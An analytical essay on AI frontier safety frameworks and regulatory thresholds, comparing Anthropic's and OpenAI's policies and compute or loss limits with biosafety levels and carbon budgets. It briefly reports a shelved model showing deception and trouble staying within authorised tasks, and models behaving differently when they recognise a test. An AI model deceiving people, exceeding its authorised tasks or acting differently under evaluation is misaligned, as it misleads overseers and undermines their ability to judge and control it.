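Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to meet. According to its version history, the standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic called the change minor, and it may have been, but a biology laboratory can't rewrite the definition of biosafety level 3 a week before it needs to comply.

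Other developers adopted the general approach. Sixteen of them signed commitments on frontier AI safety at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

### Classifying a model after building it

A virologist can look up the precautions for studying Ebola before the sample arrives, but an AI developer has to train and test a model to find out which precautions it needed, and thieves may have had a chance to steal it by then.

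In the tests described by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a developer first names a dangerous capability, such as helping people with basic technical training create and use a biological weapon. It then asks novices to simulate the main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and compares the two groups' success rates.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy built in a safety margin by calling for tests that would give warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. A year later Anthropic admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to provide this margin, and that its techniques couldn't predict such margins with confidence. It had also finished a round of tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six. The three-day delay hardly matters compared with losing the margin,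 which would have let the company classify a model before the model became dangerous.

The closest parallel in biology is an experiment that creates a new organism. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam altered the H5N1 bird flu virus until it could spread through the air between ferrets. The group couldn't look up a safety level for the new virus, so it chose an enhanced version of level 3 based on the original virus, which had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Critics still thought the experiment too risky, and in 2014 the American government paused funding for similar work. Anthropic also starts from known models, and publishes a separate risk analysis for a new public model only if it is significantly more capable than those already analysed. This is reasonable for small improvements, but it requires measuring the difference in capability first.

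Measuring capability has become harder. Developers built demanding tests to show that their models were below dangerous thresholds, but by early 2026 the models were scoring too high for the tests to show this, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026). If a model solves nearly every problem, the test can't show the limit of its ability. Results are also less reliable when a model recognises that it is being tested. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate entry-level AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required judgements "more subjective than we would like". *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* agrees with the decision to release the model under ASL-3, but argues that the process is breaking down and can't be relied on for Opus 5.

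### From levels to arguments

Anthropic rewrote its policy later that month. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), keeps the ASL-3 protections and a list of capability thresholds, but no longer sets a fixed level of safeguards for each threshold. Anthropic recommends that a developer whose model crosses a threshold make a strong argument that the model won't lead to a catastrophe. It explains that it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough.

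One threshold is still fairly precise. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI's contribution to research plausibly doubles the pace of progress, fitting two years' progress into one. If compute and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the pace, it would grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

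Anthropic also changed the commitment itself. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

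This is a reasonable concern for a company in a race, but a laboratory that studies Ebola can't move the work to biosafety level 2 because a rival has done so. The rewrite does resemble WHO's decision to replace fixed levels with case-by-case assessment. However, WHO had decades of laboratory infections to learn from, while Anthropic abandoned fixed levels because it knew too little to write them.

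Someone must also judge whether the argument is good enough. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make that decision about the company's assessment. The board and an independent trust must also approve if the case depends heavily on the claim that competitors pose similar risks anyway. Outside review is required only if the trust requests it, or if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information that readers need to judge the risk.

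Anthropic has voluntarily invited some review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines part of the company's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, but the assessment relied substantially on private evidence, including internal tests of AI research skills, so other experts can't repeat it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders whose access is similar to an employee's. He wants legislation to include them, along with testing and audits, which would make the arrangement depend less on the company's goodwill.

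### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, is simpler. The 2025 version tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing a model that has one. A Critical capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. An internal group reviews the evidence, and OpenAI's leaders decide.

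In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, as saying the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

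The case is good evidence that a company's internal standards can stop a product it wants to sell. But the reported problems concerned the model's behavior, while the High and Critical levels describe a model's capabilities. Biosafety levels have never needed this distinction, because viruses don't follow instructions. OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results. A company under more financial pressure could have accepted the same results, and outsiders might never have known.

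### A budget for carbon

A published number leaves a company less room for judgement. Climate scientists have an unusually good one, because warming rises almost in a straight line with the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. Each extra tonne in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, but the oceans also become less effective at absorbing carbon and heat, which roughly cancels this out. In 2021 the IPCC estimated 0.45 °C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C.

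People now emit about 41 billion tonnes a year, which adds

0.45 × 41/1,000 ≈ 0.018 °C.

A carbon budget reverses the calculation. If governments would accept another 0.2 °C of warming from carbon dioxide, the world could emit

0.2/0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 440 billion tonnes,

or nearly eleven years' emissions at the present rate. Using the ends of the IPCC's range gives about eight years or eighteen. Published budgets also allow for methane and other pollutants.

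The global carbon budget has much stronger support in science than in politics. The Paris Agreement sets temperature goals but doesn't divide the remaining allowable emissions among countries, and the world has nearly used up the budget for 1.5 °C. National budgets can work better. Britain has set legal limits on its emissions over successive five-year periods since 2008, and it met the first three.

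### Counting operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can apply the same rules to models below the threshold.

California's 2025 law sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Developers must publish information about each new model above the threshold when they release it. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York also uses 10^26, and Illinois has its own frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

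None of these laws limits how much compute the world may use, so none creates a budget. Crossing the threshold only gives the developer more duties, so the threshold has to be set at roughly the right level.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. This gives regulators a reason to doubt that a training-compute threshold tracks capability. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the 10^26 figure includes later stages of training, and many of the models used "considerably less". A commenter replied there that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more.

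Most of the year's Claude models therefore weren't frontier models as California defines them. The law still applies to Anthropic if any of its models crossed the threshold, because the duty to publish a safety framework falls on the company. But Anthropic wouldn't have to publish the required information about a new model below the threshold, however capable it was.

The line becomes outdated because developers keep learning to do more with the same compute. At the rate measured up to 2024, a halving every 9 to 16 months, something that took 10^26 operations would three years later take between

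10^26 / 2^(36/9) ≈ 6 × 10^24

and

10^26 / 2^(36/16) ≈ 2 × 10^25.

At the faster rate, it would fall below even the EU's threshold. If carbon dioxide behaved like this, a tonne emitted in 2029 would cause 5 to 16 times as much warming as a tonne emitted in 2026, and a carbon budget would be useless within a few years.

A lower threshold has drawbacks too. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected in November to a proposed cutoff of 10^25 operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his view that this is about 100 times below the leading models and would burden smaller developers. Kaplan's disclosure weakens the first point, since it puts most of the Claude models less than ten times above the cutoff. As for the burden, a run of 10^25 operations would take about 330 H100 chips a year at full speed, and in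 practice more than twice as many. At $30,000 a chip, that is roughly $25 million of hardware, which a start-up might have but a hobbyist wouldn't.

### Measuring loss instead

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its developer trains it further. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss has an advantage over compute because it reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms, which lower the loss a model reaches with the same amount of compute.

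But loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model is trained on tasks and rewarded for doing well. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives examples from Kaplan's data. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Each example compares models from a single company, since companies measure loss on different text and comparisons between them are unreliable.

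Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may create its own alignment problems. Anthropic would rather test the finished model's capabilities and whether it can evade monitoring, measure how much AI contributes to building new AI, and have outside evaluators check the work. This combination would be more informative than any single number, but it would bring back the testing difficulties that made numerical limits attractive.

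### A cheap first filter

Compute thresholds are easier to defend if regulators use them only to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued for this use in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), and against using compute to decide which safeguards a model needs. A developer can estimate the compute for a training run before starting it, so a regulator can ask for precautions in advance, as a biosafety committee does. Compute is also cheap to measure, and a model can't distort the measurement by behaving differently when it detects a test.

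Climate policy uses filters like this. The EU's emissions trading system covers power stations and industrial boilers with a heat capacity above 20 megawatts. Capacity is a poor guide to emissions, since a large boiler may stand idle most of the year, but the system uses it only to decide who has to take part. Operators must then work out their actual emissions and hand over an allowance for each tonne.

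Mistakes by the filter matter more in AI. A 19-megawatt boiler left out of the system can't emit very much, but a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations may be one of the most capable in the world. Legislators can reduce this problem by setting the threshold low and keeping the first duties light, or by covering every model from a company that spends heavily on AI. They can also move the threshold. The European Commission can change its threshold, and California's law requires a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions each year. Kaplan's disclosure is a good reason to lower California's threshold. California is also considering stricter rules, and in November it released next steps on mandatory safety standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

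An international treaty would have less room for error. backslashN points out that many proposed agreements rely on monitoring large computing clusters, assuming that nobody can build a dangerous model with less computing power. If developers can build frontier models with fewer than 10^26 operations, inspectors may have to monitor many more clusters.

### Limits based on estimated risk

Once a filter has picked out a model, a regulator still needs something to measure, as the emissions trading system measures tonnes of emissions. The most direct choice would be the risk itself. A government would decide how much risk to accept, then work out which capabilities it could allow.

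Suppose a government accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a catastrophic biological attack, and ten groups a year attempt one. Each group can then have at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. If each group's chance without AI is 1 in 100,000, a model could make success ten times as likely and stay within the limit. If the chance is already 1 in 10,000, any help from the model would exceed the limit. These numbers are invented. Nobody has reliable estimates of the real ones, so the same limit could permit a very helpful model or ban a slightly helpful one.

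Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts on how to make such estimates. Their paper draws on the workshop and later analysis to compare two proposals. One is to trace detailed scenarios from an AI system to a harm and estimate the risk of each. The other is to set thresholds with a Bayesian network. Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on the best method. Most work on catastrophic AI risk remains qualitative, which makes it hard to use for setting thresholds or choosing between safeguards.

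An older approach does not require estimating probabilities. The treaties banning chemical and biological weapons treat some risks as intolerable and prohibit their source outright. A similar "red line" for AI would also avoid these estimates, but somebody would still have to define the forbidden capability and test for it.

Jackson and colleagues think risk estimates need more than better mathematics. They also need independent evaluators, disclosure rules that give some people more detail than others, and institutions that keep the models up to date. Regulators have already begun to rely on such estimates without these supports. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should model and estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but the code doesn't define these methods, so developers have wide latitude to choose their own.
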